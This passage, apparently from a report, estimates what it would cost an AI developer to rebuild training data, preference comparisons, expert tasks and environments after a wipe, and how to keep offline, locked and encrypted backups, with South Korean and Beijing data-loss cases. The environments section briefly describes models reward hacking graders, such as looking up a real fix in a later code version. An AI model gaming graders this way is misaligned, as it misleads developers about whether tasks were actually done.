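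Some settings are cheap to find again. The Olmo team chose its data proportions by training many 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures, about five per data category, and predicting the best mixture from their scores. Covering 24 web topics would take about 120 models, each needing about half an H100-hour by the same rule, so the training would cost a few hundred dollars at most. The quality rules are harder to recover because people developed them by looking at text. Reflection's staff inspected the documents that each candidate rule would remove and wrote separate instructions for the model that judged each kind of page. Those instructions, the judged examples and the trained classifiers take up very little space and belong with the code in any backup.

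### Images and video

Text is small enough that a company can keep spare copies, but the ten million hours of video assumed earlier take up 10 PB, over 150 times the size of the curated text. A company is therefore more likely to have only one copy of its video and to lose all of it in a wipe. Public archives hold much of the original text but not much of the original video. Common Crawl can't replace images or video because its archived HTML pages contain only links to them.

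The main obstacle to collecting the video again would be that video tends to sit on a few large platforms, while web pages are spread over millions of sites. If ten million hour-long videos were on one platform and the crawler waited 70 seconds between requests, it would need 22 years. At ten requests a second it would need twelve days, but the platform would have to allow that rate, and its owner may be a competing AI developer. The network would be a smaller obstacle. Each of Chan's machines handled about 1 GB a second, and at that rate twelve of them could download 10 PB in ten days.

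Training on images and video also requires descriptions, which a model can write. If a chip describes ten pictures a second, a billion images take 28,000 chip-hours, or $69,000. Describing one frame for every ten seconds of video would take 100,000 chip-hours, or $250,000. At 1 KB each, the descriptions of a billion images take up only about 1 TB. If the descriptions and links survive, the company can download the images and videos again without having to describe them again, but any that their owners have removed are lost.

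### A worked estimate for one text dataset

Suppose a wipe destroys a curated dataset of 15 trillion tokens and the company's copies of the raw data, but the code, settings and classifiers survive. The company starts again from 100 Common Crawl snapshots, which contain 270 billion pages, and a billion recoverable PDF pages. The Common Crawl total is close to the 245 billion pages used for Beam and the 253 billion used for Olmo 3. The company uses 10,000 processor cores at $0.10 each per hour and 1,000 H100s at $2.50 each per hour.

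The estimate uses the OpenGPT-X figures for the cost of filtering and removing duplicates. The main uncertainty is the cost of extracting text from HTML. Chan's parser handled 160 pages a second on one core, but it mainly looked for links, so the estimate assumes that careful extraction is ten times slower. It also assumes that one chip transcribes four PDF pages a second, and that the text passes through three classifiers that each need as much compute as FineWeb's.

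| Step | Work | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting text from HTML | 4.7 million core-hours | $470,000 | 20 days |
| Filtering and removing duplicates | 0.44 million core-hours | $44,000 | 2 days |
| Quality classifiers, three passes | 18,000 H100-hours | $45,000 | 18 hours |
| Transcribing PDFs | 69,000 H100-hours | $174,000 | 3 days |
| Total, one step after another | | $730,000 | 25 days |

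Mixing and tokenizing add little. If filtering and removing duplicates cost as much per snapshot as they did for Noor, the total rises by about $95,000 and four days. Downloading the archives, rerunning failed jobs and checking the result might double the time to seven weeks. The computing would still cost less than a thousandth as much as a $1.2 billion training run.

If a training cluster has to wait for the data, the delay costs more than the computing. At $6 million a day, leaving 100,000 H100s idle for 25 days would cost $150 million. But the cluster would also have about 100 usable CPU cores for every eight H100s, or 1.25 million in total. Those could do all the extraction, filtering and duplicate removal in about four hours if storage could keep up. A company with such a cluster could probably have its text back in one or two weeks, with most of that time spent on downloading and checking.

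If the settings are also lost, the company has to search for them again, which adds $200,000 at FineWeb's scale and several million dollars at Beam's. Essential-Web estimates that curating data by training a new classifier takes weeks to months. Replacing the two million scanned books would add $20 million, 27 times the cost of all the computing in the table, and buying them could take longer than everything else.

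## Replacing human preference data and expert-written tasks

Public archives hold copies of much pretraining text, but not the data a developer collects for post-training. The developer pays people to rate answers, write examples and set tasks, often for its use alone. Replacing that work would depend more on people's time than on chips.

### What developers collect and how they use it

Written answers are the simplest kind. A person writes the reply the model should have given, or corrects the one it gave, and the developer trains the model to imitate the result, a method called supervised fine-tuning.

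The developer uses the preference comparisons described earlier to train a reward model, which scores answers. The developer then trains the main model by reinforcement learning to write answers that score well. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose and collect this data, describes the method Anthropic reported in a 2022 paper. Anthropic dropped every pair in which the rater had only the weakest preference and gave all the others equal weight.

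Specialists also write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematics problems hard enough to make the model fail, then correct its answer, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish news article in Dagens PS on what this work pays. For reinforcement learning, the grader can be a program that checks the result or a model that judges it against a written list of criteria (a rubric).

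Many tasks also need an environment for the model to work in. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI's newsletter, describe a copy of Airbnb where the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing and a copy of Excel where it must build a pivot table. Such an environment can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one. Developers also reuse the model's successful attempts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.

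Users supply feedback too, by rating answers or choosing between two shown side by side. *Users as Annotators* (2025) studies how to train on those choices. This feedback costs the developer almost nothing, but users have less reason than paid raters to read both answers carefully.

### Volumes and prices

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected over a million comparisons for the model in 14 weekly batches, or about 71,000 a week. Developers seldom publish such counts for newer models, so spending is a better guide to current volumes.

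Mercor, a firm that recruits experts for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% came from model developers, and Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to the people who do the work. These figures come from *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the American outlet The Information.

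Mercor's average rate is $111 an hour, according to Dagens PS. It advertises $110 to $250 for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. The industry average is $31, and simple tasks pay $12 to $25. Mercor says it pays out over $4 million a day. At $111 an hour, that buys about 36,000 hours of work a day, equivalent to 8,400 people working 30 hours a week. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), counts more than five million experts in its network, so most of them can't be doing much paid work at any one time.

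Barber and Denain's interviewees said that tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, and that a few especially complex programming tasks cost $20,000. A replica of a website costs about $20,000, and a copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. A developer that wants to be the only customer pays four to five times as much. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

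### Compared with the cost of computing

Whether human data costs more than computing depends mostly on how much of the computing one counts. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, added up the 2024 revenues of the main data-labelling firms and found that they came to about 3.1 times the cost of the final training runs behind that year's leading models. But final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. If the same was true of the other developers, the data cost about 30% as much as all the developers' research compute. Some of the labelling firms' revenue probably came from customers that don't train frontier models.

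Zhu and Kang's two case studies depend on an assumed price per item. They estimate that the reinforcement-learning data for MiniMax-M1, about 140,000 samples, would have cost $14 million at $100 each, or 28 times the $500,000 spent on computing. That price applies only if people labelled the samples, and MiniMax may have had another model produce some of them. Even $14 million would be a tenth of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research compute in the twelve months to September 2025. In the other case study, a small model that writes database queries took $360 of computing and an estimated $60,000 of annotations.

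The 2026 figures make human data look cheaper. Mercor's revenue from all its model-developer customers was about $560 million in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic alone spent at least $5.93 billion in the same six months on computing for training, research and its own use of Claude. If Anthropic did spend $1 billion a year on environments, that would equal about 8% of what it would spend on that computing in a year at the same rate.

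Forecasts disagree about whether this share will grow. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes old OpenAI projections in which the company's spending on training data falls from $500 million a year to $200 million towards the end of the decade. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue expects developers to spend over $100 billion a year on data by 2030, because the free text on the internet is running out.

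*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) gives a much larger estimate, for the cost of paying people to write the training datasets of 64 models from scratch. A developer recovering from a wipe would not face that cost, since most of the text in such datasets still exists elsewhere.

### Collecting it again

Suppose a wipe destroys a million comparisons, and a rater needs ten minutes for each. Replacing them would take 167,000 hours and cost $8.3 million at $50 an hour. A thousand people working 30 hours a week would finish in just under six weeks. The cost would be $5.2 million at the industry average of $31 an hour, and $18.5 million at Mercor's average of $111.

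Expert tasks take longer. The table assumes 100,000 tasks, five hours to write each one, and $111 an hour. In the last row, a second expert spends two hours solving each task without seeing the answer, to show that the task can be solved. The billed price is one and a half times the pay, because a firm like Mercor keeps about a third of what it charges.

| Work to repeat | Hours | Pay | Billed price | Time for 1,000 people at 30 hours a week |
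|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million comparisons | 167,000 | $8.3 million | $12.5 million | 6 weeks |
| 100,000 expert tasks | 500,000 | $56 million | $83 million | 17 weeks |
| The same tasks, each solved by a second expert | 700,000 | $78 million | $117 million | 23 weeks |

The billed price without the second expert is about $830 a task, well within the range that Barber and Denain heard. A frontier developer may own many such tasks. If Anthropic spent $1 billion on tasks at that price, it would own 1.2 million, and writing them again would take all of Mercor's experts five and a half months at their current pace.

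Hiring more people would shorten these times only up to a point. Mercor's chief executive says demand from the AI developers is three to four times what the company can supply, so a developer in a hurry would have to outbid its rivals or take experts off its own new projects. The interviewees also thought finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. One worry is that contractors use a chatbot to write the tasks. A developer that hired a thousand people at once would get worse tasks at first, and might not notice until it had trained on them.

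Collecting a million comparisons took Meta 14 weeks, more than twice as long as in the example. Meta was adding raters during that time, and it kept updating the model whose answers they compared. A developer replacing lost data could skip the updates and collect all the comparisons on its current model.

Raters find it harder to choose between a better model's answers. As Llama 2 improved, raters called the two answers nearly equal much more often, and strong preferences became rarer. If half of the new comparisons were too close to call and the developer dropped them, as Anthropic did with close comparisons in 2022, it would need to collect two million comparisons to keep one million. That would take eleven weeks and cost $16.7 million in pay.

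### Environments

SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of replica websites to train its ChatGPT Agent, and that developers buy each one once and reuse it for later models. Three hundred replicas at $20,000 each would cost $6 million to buy again. The seller could probably deliver them within days if it kept its master copies.

Rebuilding environments from nothing would be much slower. Deeptune, a start-up that Mercor bought in 2026, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. Much of the work goes into the graders. Models find ways to get a high score without doing the task, which engineers call reward hacking. In a programming task, for example, a model may look up the real fix in a later version of the code. Developers find many of these tricks only by running a model on the task and reading what it did, and then repair the grader. The seller's master copy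 would lack any repairs that the developer made after delivery.

The developer would also have to remeasure how hard each task is, because the model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. Interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and sometimes dropped a task once the model passed it about 70% of the time. Mechanize, which sells environments, estimates in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that the computing for 64 attempts at one task costs $480, assuming 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens. At that rate, 100,000 replacement tasks would cost $48 million, nearly as much as the experts' pay for writing them.

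The real figure would probably be lower, because a developer pays less than $15 per million tokens to run its own model, Mechanize's token count is a projection for long tasks, and the developer could train on the attempts as well as measure them. Mechanize also assumes that a developer uses each task five times, for a total of $2,400. It argues that developers shouldn't economize on tasks that cost so much to run, a conclusion that also suits its business.

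### Why so little data can still be hard to back up

A million human preference comparisons would fit on a memory stick, and ten thousand environments take up less space than one full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model. So size can't be the reason people in the industry often describe human data as hard to back up.

Privacy is a better reason not to keep user feedback in a backup designed to resist deletion. Users' conversations may contain names, medical details or a client's documents, and a company that has promised to delete them on request can't easily do so in such a backup. The developer can reduce the problem by storing user feedback separately from the work of paid raters and experts, which should contain much less personal data.

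Access rules can also keep these files out of backups. Barber and Denain say that some developers build environments themselves partly to keep their training priorities confidential, since the tasks and rubrics show what a company wants its next model to do. A team that lets only a few people open these files may be reluctant to include them in a general backup, because the backup's administrators could then read them. Encrypting the files first would solve this, as long as the key also survives the wipe.

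The data also changes constantly as raters deliver new batches, engineers repair graders, and teams retire tasks that have become too easy. Meta's later batches were larger than its early ones, so a copy made after the tenth of the 14 batches would have lacked more than 29% of the comparisons. With weekly copies, a wipe would have destroyed at most one batch. An average batch took about 12,000 hours at ten minutes per comparison, or $600,000 at $50 an hour.

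The last difficulty is that the files are in many places, because a developer may buy from several firms while its own teams write more tasks. Each may also use a different format. Some graders depend on a particular software version or a particular judge model. If the backup contains the tasks but not the judge model, the restored tasks will give different scores. A developer can overcome all these obstacles with planning, some staff time and no new technology.

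### How much of it keeps its value

Paying the same raters again would not reproduce the old judgements, because they would be judging different answers, their instructions may have changed, and some of them will have left. How much this matters depends on how useful the old judgements still were.

Old preference comparisons lose value because a better model no longer makes the mistakes they correct. *Users as Annotators* estimates that, on one set of prompts, people would prefer the answers of a model with 7 billion parameters to those of one with half a billion 98% of the time. A rater comparing two such answers adds very little information, since the result is nearly certain beforehand. Similarly, a comparison of two poor answers from an old model may not teach a much better model anything it doesn't already do.

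Expert tasks can go out of date even faster. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician, writes problems for the data firm Surge AI. According to Dagens PS, he designs some that he is sure no model will solve for two years, and the latest ChatGPT then solves them within half an hour. A task that the model now solves every time is not worth paying to replace. If the model already solved a third of the 100,000 tasks in the table every time, replacing the rest would cost $56 million, instead of $83 million for all of them.

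Other evidence suggests that old data stays useful. Anthropic first trained its 2022 reward models on votes from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, which rated text written by people rather than models. *Users as Annotators* used Anthropic's HH comparisons three years after their release. Prompts keep more of their value than judgements, because raters can compare a new model's answers to the same prompts. SemiAnalysis reports that developers keep old attempts and logs from environments and reuse them in later training.

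User feedback is the hardest data to replace with something equivalent, though collecting the same amount again is often easier. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public website where visitors compare answers from two models. It collected about 240,000 votes from over 90,000 people between April 2023 and January 2024, and by the end of that period it was getting 1,000 to 2,000 a day. At that rate, a million votes would take between 500 days and nearly three years. A company with a popular product could collect them much faster. If it handles a billion messages a day, asks for a comparison on one in 10,000 and gets an answer a tenth of the time, it will have a million comparisons in 100 days.

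Collecting votes from small groups of users would take much longer. Most languages on Chatbot Arena each had less than 2% of the conversations, or at most 40 votes a day, so collecting 10,000 votes in one of them would take 250 days or more. The company could not collect users' reactions again for a model it has since withdrawn. Those reactions would be of little use in training the next model, but investigators might want them if the old model turned out to have harmed people.

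A surviving reward model would help replace the ordinary comparisons, because its weights hold much of what it learned from the lost ones. The company could use it to score new pairs of answers within hours and pay people to judge only the pairs with close scores. But the model would repeat its old mistakes, which would be harder to trace without the original judgements.

Losing the preference comparisons would mostly mean spending several million dollars and a couple of months to replace them, and the new comparisons may suit the next model better than the originals. The expert-written tasks that models still fail are worth more, because replacing each one costs hundreds of dollars and takes hours of a specialist's time.

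### Contractors' copies

An intruder with only the developer's passwords could not reach a data firm's copy. How useful that copy would be depends on what the contract let the firm keep.

Data contractors have a business reason to keep data that they sell to several customers. Mercor's website, for example, advertises off-the-shelf data. A developer could probably download such data again, but its rivals can buy the same files. When a developer pays for exclusive use, the contractor can't resell the data and may have agreed to delete it after delivery. Contractors therefore probably have the most complete copies of the data that is easiest to replace.

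Even a complete copy from the data firm would contain only what the firm delivered. The developer would have to repeat its filtering, its repairs to the graders and its measurements of task difficulty. If the raters worked on the developer's website, the firm may never have had the comparisons. The firm also would not have tasks written by the developer's staff or feedback from the developer's users.

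Data firms are also targets. In March 2026, Mercor was hit by a supply-chain attack, which reaches a company through software or services it depends on. Meta stopped working with the firm and had not resumed by July, 茄子 reports. A developer whose data was wiped after such an attack would have to check the firm's copies for tampering before training on them, and might already have suspended the contract that entitled it to those copies. A developer could avoid most of this uncertainty by specifying in each contract how long the firm keeps the data and how quickly it must return a copy, and by testing a return once.

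## What offline copies cost and why they may be missing

A developer that would rather not rely on its contractors' or cloud partners' copies has to make its own. The files that would be hardest to replace take a few hours to copy and cost about a hundred dollars a month to store. If a frontier developer has no offline copy of them, secrecy, legal duties or a belief that the files are too big are more likely reasons than the money or time required.

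### Time and price

A 100-gigabit line carries 12.5 GB a second, or 1.08 PB a day. The table uses that speed and Amazon's September 2026 list prices for Deep Archive, its cheapest storage class. Storage costs $0.99 per terabyte a month, and the slowest retrieval costs $2.50 per terabyte. The tape column assumes $100 cartridges that hold 18 TB each.

| Amount | Copying time at 100 gigabits a second | Cloud archive, per month | Retrieval fee | Tape cartridges |
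|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 TB | 13 minutes | $10 | $25 | 1 ($100) |
| 1 PB | 22 hours | $990 | $2,500 | 56 ($5,600) |
| 600 PB | 555 days | $594,000 | $1.5 million | 33,334 ($3.3 million) |

The archive price has hardly changed since StorageNewsletter (2019) reported it as a dollar per terabyte a month. Amazon claimed at the launch that this was significantly cheaper than running a tape library, according to Blocks and Files, a storage news site. This is plausible for small amounts, because a company that needs one cartridge still has to buy a drive. At 600 PB, cartridges and 32 drives at an assumed $5,000 each would cost $3.5 million, or six months of archive fees, before adding robots, buildings and staff.

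The number of drives also limits how fast copies can be written. A drive that writes 400 MB a second needs 29 days to fill 56 cartridges, and it takes 32 such drives to keep up with a 100-gigabit line.

Restoring data takes longer than copying it, because the archive first has to load the files from slow storage. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, promises retrieval from Deep Archive within 12 hours, but a cheap bulk request for petabytes can take 48. With another 22 hours for the transfer, a petabyte would be back in about three days. AWS also charges its standard storage rate for the temporary copy it makes during a restore. For a petabyte, that is up to $5,400 a week, twice the bulk retrieval fee. Amazon charges separately for moving data out of its cloud.

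The newest checkpoint shouldn't be in the slowest archive, because leaving 100,000 H100s idle during a twelve-hour retrieval costs $3 million at the price used earlier. Amazon has another archive class that returns files in milliseconds for $4 per terabyte a month, so storing a 12 TB checkpoint there would cost $48 a month instead of $12.

Older checkpoints can go to Deep Archive, which bills every file for at least 180 days. Sending one 12 TB checkpoint a day for a 90-day run would take 16 minutes a day and cost about $6,400 in total. Daily copies reduced the expected loss by $267,000 in the earlier example, which assumed a one-in-a-thousand chance of a wipe during the run. They would cover their storage cost even if the chance were one in 40,000. If an engineer also spent the whole three months on them, at an assumed cost of $100,000, the break-even chance would rise to one in 2,500.

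### Which stores to copy whole

Using the sizes assumed at the start, a developer's most valuable files total about 100 TB. They are the final and pretrained weights (4 TB), one full checkpoint (12 TB), the curated text (60 TB), ten thousand reinforcement-learning environments (10 TB), a million preference comparisons (10 GB), the measurements from ten thousand small experiments (16 TB), and the code and settings, which take up almost no space. Copying them all would take a little over two hours, and storing them would cost about $100 a month.

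Stores of one to ten petabytes are also small enough to copy whole. Copying the raw web crawl would take a day. Copying the ten million hours of video would take nine days, and storing that copy would cost $9,900 a month.

A store of hundreds of petabytes may grow faster than one line can copy it. OpenAI's data platform grew by about 7.5 PB a day between January and May 2026, seven times what a 100-gigabit line carries. More lines would solve this, since OpenAI's 600 PB move to a second cloud provider must have averaged about 930 gigabits a second. A company could make a complete copy of a store this size, but it would have to pay for the network and $7.1 million a year for storage.

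A company can choose which part to copy by comparing what each terabyte would cost to replace. The replacement costs below come from the earlier estimates.

| File | Size | Replacement cost | Cost per TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million preference comparisons | 10 GB | $12.5 million | $1.25 billion |
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model, if its training run matched Grok 4's | 2 TB | $1.2 billion | $600 million |
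| Text of 2 million scanned books | 0.8 TB | $20 million | $25 million |
| Descriptions of 1 billion images | 1 TB | $69,000 | $69,000 |
| Curated text, 15 trillion tokens | 60 TB | $730,000 | $12,000 |

Storing a terabyte in the archive for a year costs about $12. If the chance of a wipe is one in a thousand a year, a copy pays for itself when replacing a terabyte would cost more than $12,000. The computing needed to replace the curated text costs only just that much per terabyte, but a training cluster left waiting for the text would cost far more. By the same test, copying 600 PB of product-usage tables makes sense only if losing them would cost over $7.1 billion. A company would probably copy its billing and customer records and leave out most of the rest.

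Reinforcement-learning samples are a harder case, since no amount of computing would reproduce them. At 50 PB they would take 46 days to copy and cost $50,000 a month to store, which a frontier developer can afford. If the samples reach hundreds of petabytes, the company could keep all those from models it released and a random 1% of the others. A 1% sample would almost certainly contain an example of a trick that a model used a thousand times, but would have only about a 10% chance of containing one it used ten times. Investigators trying to find when a habit first appeared would therefore still want the complete record for any model in use.

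### A copy that the same account cannot delete

The best-known rule for backups, recommended in TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*, is 3-2-1: three copies, on two kinds of media, with one at another site. A company can follow this rule and still lose everything in an attack, because the rule doesn't limit who can delete the copies. If one administrator's account controls the training storage, the cloud archive and the tape library, anyone who steals its password can wipe all three.

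Durability figures can mislead for the same reason. Amazon keeps everything in Deep Archive in at least three separate locations and designs it to lose no more than one file in a hundred billion each year. A company with ten million files there would expect to lose one every ten thousand years. These figures cover only hardware failure, and a valid delete command removes every copy, as it does with database replicas.

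Write-once storage closes this gap. The company sets a retention date when it saves a file, and until then the storage system refuses any command to change or delete it. Some systems let a specially authorized administrator lift the lock, but under stricter settings nobody can. An intruder can still save damaged files as new versions, so the company needs to keep copies from before the intrusion began. Under the stricter settings, a company that accidentally locked 600 PB for a year would owe the $7.1 million even if it noticed the mistake the next day.

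A lock also doesn't help if the company loses access to the provider. Tom's Hardware's *PBS broadcaster loses access to 50TB of data* reports that a public television station lost access to 70 years of programmes when its storage vendor went out of business. A second archive copy of those 50 TB would cost about $50 a month at Amazon's prices. In June 2026 a fire damaged a Delhi data centre, and a company that sells SIM cards said it might have lost over 20 years of records. In Reuters's *Tata Delhi data centre fire sparks data loss fears; Google Cloud disrupted*, the company's chief executive said that the provider had not restored a backup 20 days after the fire, and that he doubted one existed.

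For the strongest separation, different people should run the backups, using accounts that the main administrators can't reset. RAND recommends several controls against theft that would also suit backups. At the third of its five security levels, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. At the fourth, a change to the code that handles weights must wait, for example for 24 hours, so that others can notice and block it. RAND also recommends keeping logs of access to weights on a network that receives data through a one-way link, which lets in records but not commands. A company could build its backup store the same way, so staff would have to visit the site to delete anything.

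Ransomware attackers target backups. Veeam, which sells backup software, lists disabling or corrupting them as one of three common attack patterns in *Ransomware Trends and Response Strategies Every Organization Needs to Know*. *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), by the security firm Sophos, surveyed 2,158 organizations that ransomware had hit in the previous year. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of cases, and 66% of those victims restored files from backups. So attackers could have destroyed every backup for at most roughly the other 34%, which also includes victims that had no backups or chose to pay instead.

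These victims could usually recover data another way, by paying the attackers. In the same survey, 48% of those with encrypted data paid and got data back, and only 2% recovered nothing. At least 16% must have both paid and used backups, perhaps because the backups were incomplete. An attacker who only wants to destroy data has no key to sell, so a victim without a working backup would lose its files. The surveyed organizations had between 100 and 5,000 employees, and a frontier developer may face more capable attackers.

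A company can only learn whether a copy works by restoring it. For a checkpoint, this means loading it on a cluster, training for a few hundred steps and comparing the loss with the original run's. Testing on 10,000 H100s for two hours would cost $50,000, but a smaller cluster would do if the model fits on it. A Veeam survey, reported by Compare the Cloud, linked tested recovery to better outcomes after ransomware. It also found that 40% of organizations that had raised their security budgets recovered all their data, compared with 16% of those that had not. Richer or better-run companies might have recovered better anyway, and Veeam benefits if customers spend more.

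### Secrecy against survival

Advice on preventing theft limits the number of copies. At RAND's second security level, the company centralizes all copies of the weights on "a limited number of access-controlled and monitored systems". At the third level, it keeps them in a few centrally managed places, and no more than 20 people can make another copy. Each new copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. If every daily checkpoint counted as a new copy, a 90-day run would need 90 approvals, so the company would want to approve the whole schedule in advance.

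Suppose each copy of the weights has a 1% chance a year of being stolen and a 1% chance of being destroyed, all independent of each other. With three copies instead of one, the chance of a theft rises from 1% to about 3%, while the chance of losing every copy falls from 1% to one in a million. A developer that cares about both risks would want a second and perhaps a third copy, but would gain little from a tenth. The calculation fails if one account can delete all three copies, because the chances of destruction are then no longer independent.

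RAND's fourth level allows several protected sites, each with its own copy. It also caps the data leaving a site over the network at a small share of the weights' size, for example 5% a year. At that rate, sending a copy of a lost model from one site to another would take 20 years. The developer would have to put the second copy in place beforehand, or have approved staff carry it on a drive. The cap covers only traffic leaving the site, so it wouldn't affect restoring from a backup inside the same site.

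This conflict affects only some files. Weights and full checkpoints need the strictest protection, and the tasks and rubrics that reveal a company's plans need some protection. A rival gains little from the public web crawl, so the company can keep spare copies wherever storage is cheap.

### Encrypted copies and divided keys

A developer can keep more copies without giving thieves more to steal if it encrypts each one and stores the key elsewhere. RAND's third level bars third parties from access to the weights, but the developer could still leave an encrypted copy with an outside vault because the vault couldn't read it. A thief would then need the key, which is only 32 bytes long.

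RAND's fifth and strictest security level forbids any system for recovering lost keys, so if a key goes missing the data are "lost forever". That rule suits a working copy when other copies exist. If it applied to every copy and they all shared one key, an intruder could make the company's models unrecoverable by deleting that 32-byte key.

The usual solution is to divide the key. Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7, and the company wants any three of five people to be able to recover it. It picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and forms the curve

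f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x²

Each person receives one point on the curve: f(1) = 12, f(2) = 23, f(3) = 40, f(4) = 63 or f(5) = 92. Any three points determine the curve, and its value at zero is the key. For the first three people, the key is 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Two points are not enough, because for every possible key there is a curve of this kind that passes through both. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed prime, so that nobody can infer anything about the key from the size of a share.

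If each person has a 5% chance of losing their share, the company loses the key only when three or more go missing, a chance of about one in 860. A thief with a 5% chance of getting each share has the same chance of getting the key. If the company required all five shares, a thief would almost never succeed, but the company would have a 23% chance of locking itself out. These odds assume that each share is lost or stolen independently, so the five people shouldn't all keep their shares in the same building or password manager.

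The company also has to keep the backup's key out of the system that manages its everyday keys. Otherwise, an intruder who took over that system could make both the working files and the backup unreadable by deleting their keys. Restore tests should start by reassembling the key from its shares, since a test with a key that is already loaded wouldn't reveal that two people had lost their shares.

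### Duties to delete and duties to keep

Locked backups also create a legal problem, because users' data is hard to delete from them. European privacy law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have a company erase their personal data, and the company normally has a month to respond. A copyright settlement may require a developer to destroy its copies of particular books or articles, including any in its backups.

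The company can avoid this problem by encrypting each user's data with a separate key and deleting the key when the user asks for erasure. That makes the user's data unreadable in every copy, however long that copy is locked. Keys for a billion users would take up 32 GB. The company would keep each backup of the key list for only a few weeks, so that deleted keys disappear from the backups too. If it lost the list and every backup, it would lose all the users' data, so the backups need as much protection as the data.

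The same method works for licensed or disputed material if the company gives each source its own key or its own set of tapes. Otherwise, removing one publisher's articles from a petabyte of mixed tapes means reading every cartridge and writing a new set, which would take one drive about two months.

Courts can also order a company to keep records, such as users' conversations, while a lawsuit continues. A locked copy helps with those files because the company can show that nobody has altered or deleted them. A backup system therefore needs to be able to extend the lock on some files and make others unreadable.

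### The South Korean fire

On 26 September 2025 a fire broke out in the Daejeon data centre of the National Information Resources Service, which runs the South Korean government's computers. The service had decided to move its lithium batteries to the basement because of a fire at another data centre in 2022. According to an audit described in Financial News' *BAI* (2026), the contractors illegally passed the work on, and two firms without the required registration dismantled the racks without fully cutting the power. Auditors presumed that sparks between two battery racks started the fire.

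The fire put 647 government systems out of action and directly damaged 96 of them. One of the 96 was G-Drive, an online store for officials' working files, unrelated to Google. It held 858 TB for 125,000 users, and the government declared it a total loss within a week, according to Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*. Each official could store up to 30 GB, and the government had told staff to save files there instead of on their office computers. Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way* puts the loss at about eight years of data.

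The other 95 systems had backups. An interior ministry official told Asia Business Daily that G-Drive was an exception because it was "large-capacity, low-performance storage". An unnamed source quoted by Tom's Hardware said G-Drive was too large to back up.

The size of the data is a poor explanation for the missing backup. Copying 858 TB takes 19 hours over a 100-gigabit line and eight days over a 10-gigabit line. Storing it at Amazon's archive price would cost $850 a month. To keep its files out of a foreign company's cloud, the government could have stored them on 48 tapes costing $4,800. After the first copy, only changes need copying. If 1% of the data changed each day, that would take 11 minutes a day over a 100-gigabit line. The official's wording suggests that the service chose what to back up by storage type, without considering what the files were worth.

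Some of the work survived by luck or in other systems. Officials also filed documents for approval in a separate system called Onnara, so the ministry believed it still had the final versions of government reports. Asia Business Daily's *Turn On Hidden Files and Change to .hwp* describes how staff shared instructions for recovering G-Drive documents from hidden files on their own computers. The Ministry of Personnel Management had kept all its work on G-Drive, and its operations nearly stopped.

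The other systems had backups but were slow to recover. None of the 96 had a standby server ready to take over, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). The government had completed a building for a backup centre in Gongju in 2023, but the centre had no disaster-recovery system. The auditors found that the service had set no recovery time targets and began with the most damaged rooms instead of the most important systems. Twelve of 58 top-priority systems took more than three weeks to restore. Full recovery took 95 days, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026), and the auditors put the total damage from the fire, including social costs, at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million).

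Secrecy also played a part. Five months before the fire, the National Fire Agency decided to inspect the data centre. The Korea Times reports that an official there turned the inspectors away because the server rooms were a security zone.

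## Published loss figures and a worked estimate for a whole company

The South Korean auditors estimated the cost of losing government services and officials' working files. For AI models and training data, two published figures offer a starting point: a damages award in a Beijing criminal case and a security vendor's estimate. Both are tiny compared with what a frontier developer spends.

### A deletion in Beijing

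In January 2024 an engineer surnamed Wang joined the AI short-drama department of a technology company in Beijing. After a reorganization that summer, the department told its staff three times to move their files to another server cluster, because it would soon lose the right to use the old one. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), based on an account by China's top prosecutors, reports that Wang acknowledged the messages. On 3 September he logged in to the old cluster anyway, using an account that still worked. He found none of his own department's files there and tried to list the AI games department's files. When the system responded slowly, he used administrator rights to delete everything in that directory, then went home.

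The command ran for 17 hours before maintenance staff noticed and stopped it. By then it had deleted 89 TB, including training material that the games department had gathered over years and its own models for making 3D objects from text and for rendering images. The company halted its research projects to repair the data. Wang argued that he thought nobody needed the files. Prosecutors found messages in which he had agreed to run another engineer's models on the company's machines, and concluded that he had deleted the files to make room for them. In March 2026 a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan, about $30,000. 长江云新闻's *一条代码17小时删掉公司89TB的AI模型及训练数据* (2026) reports that his appeal failed on 26 June.

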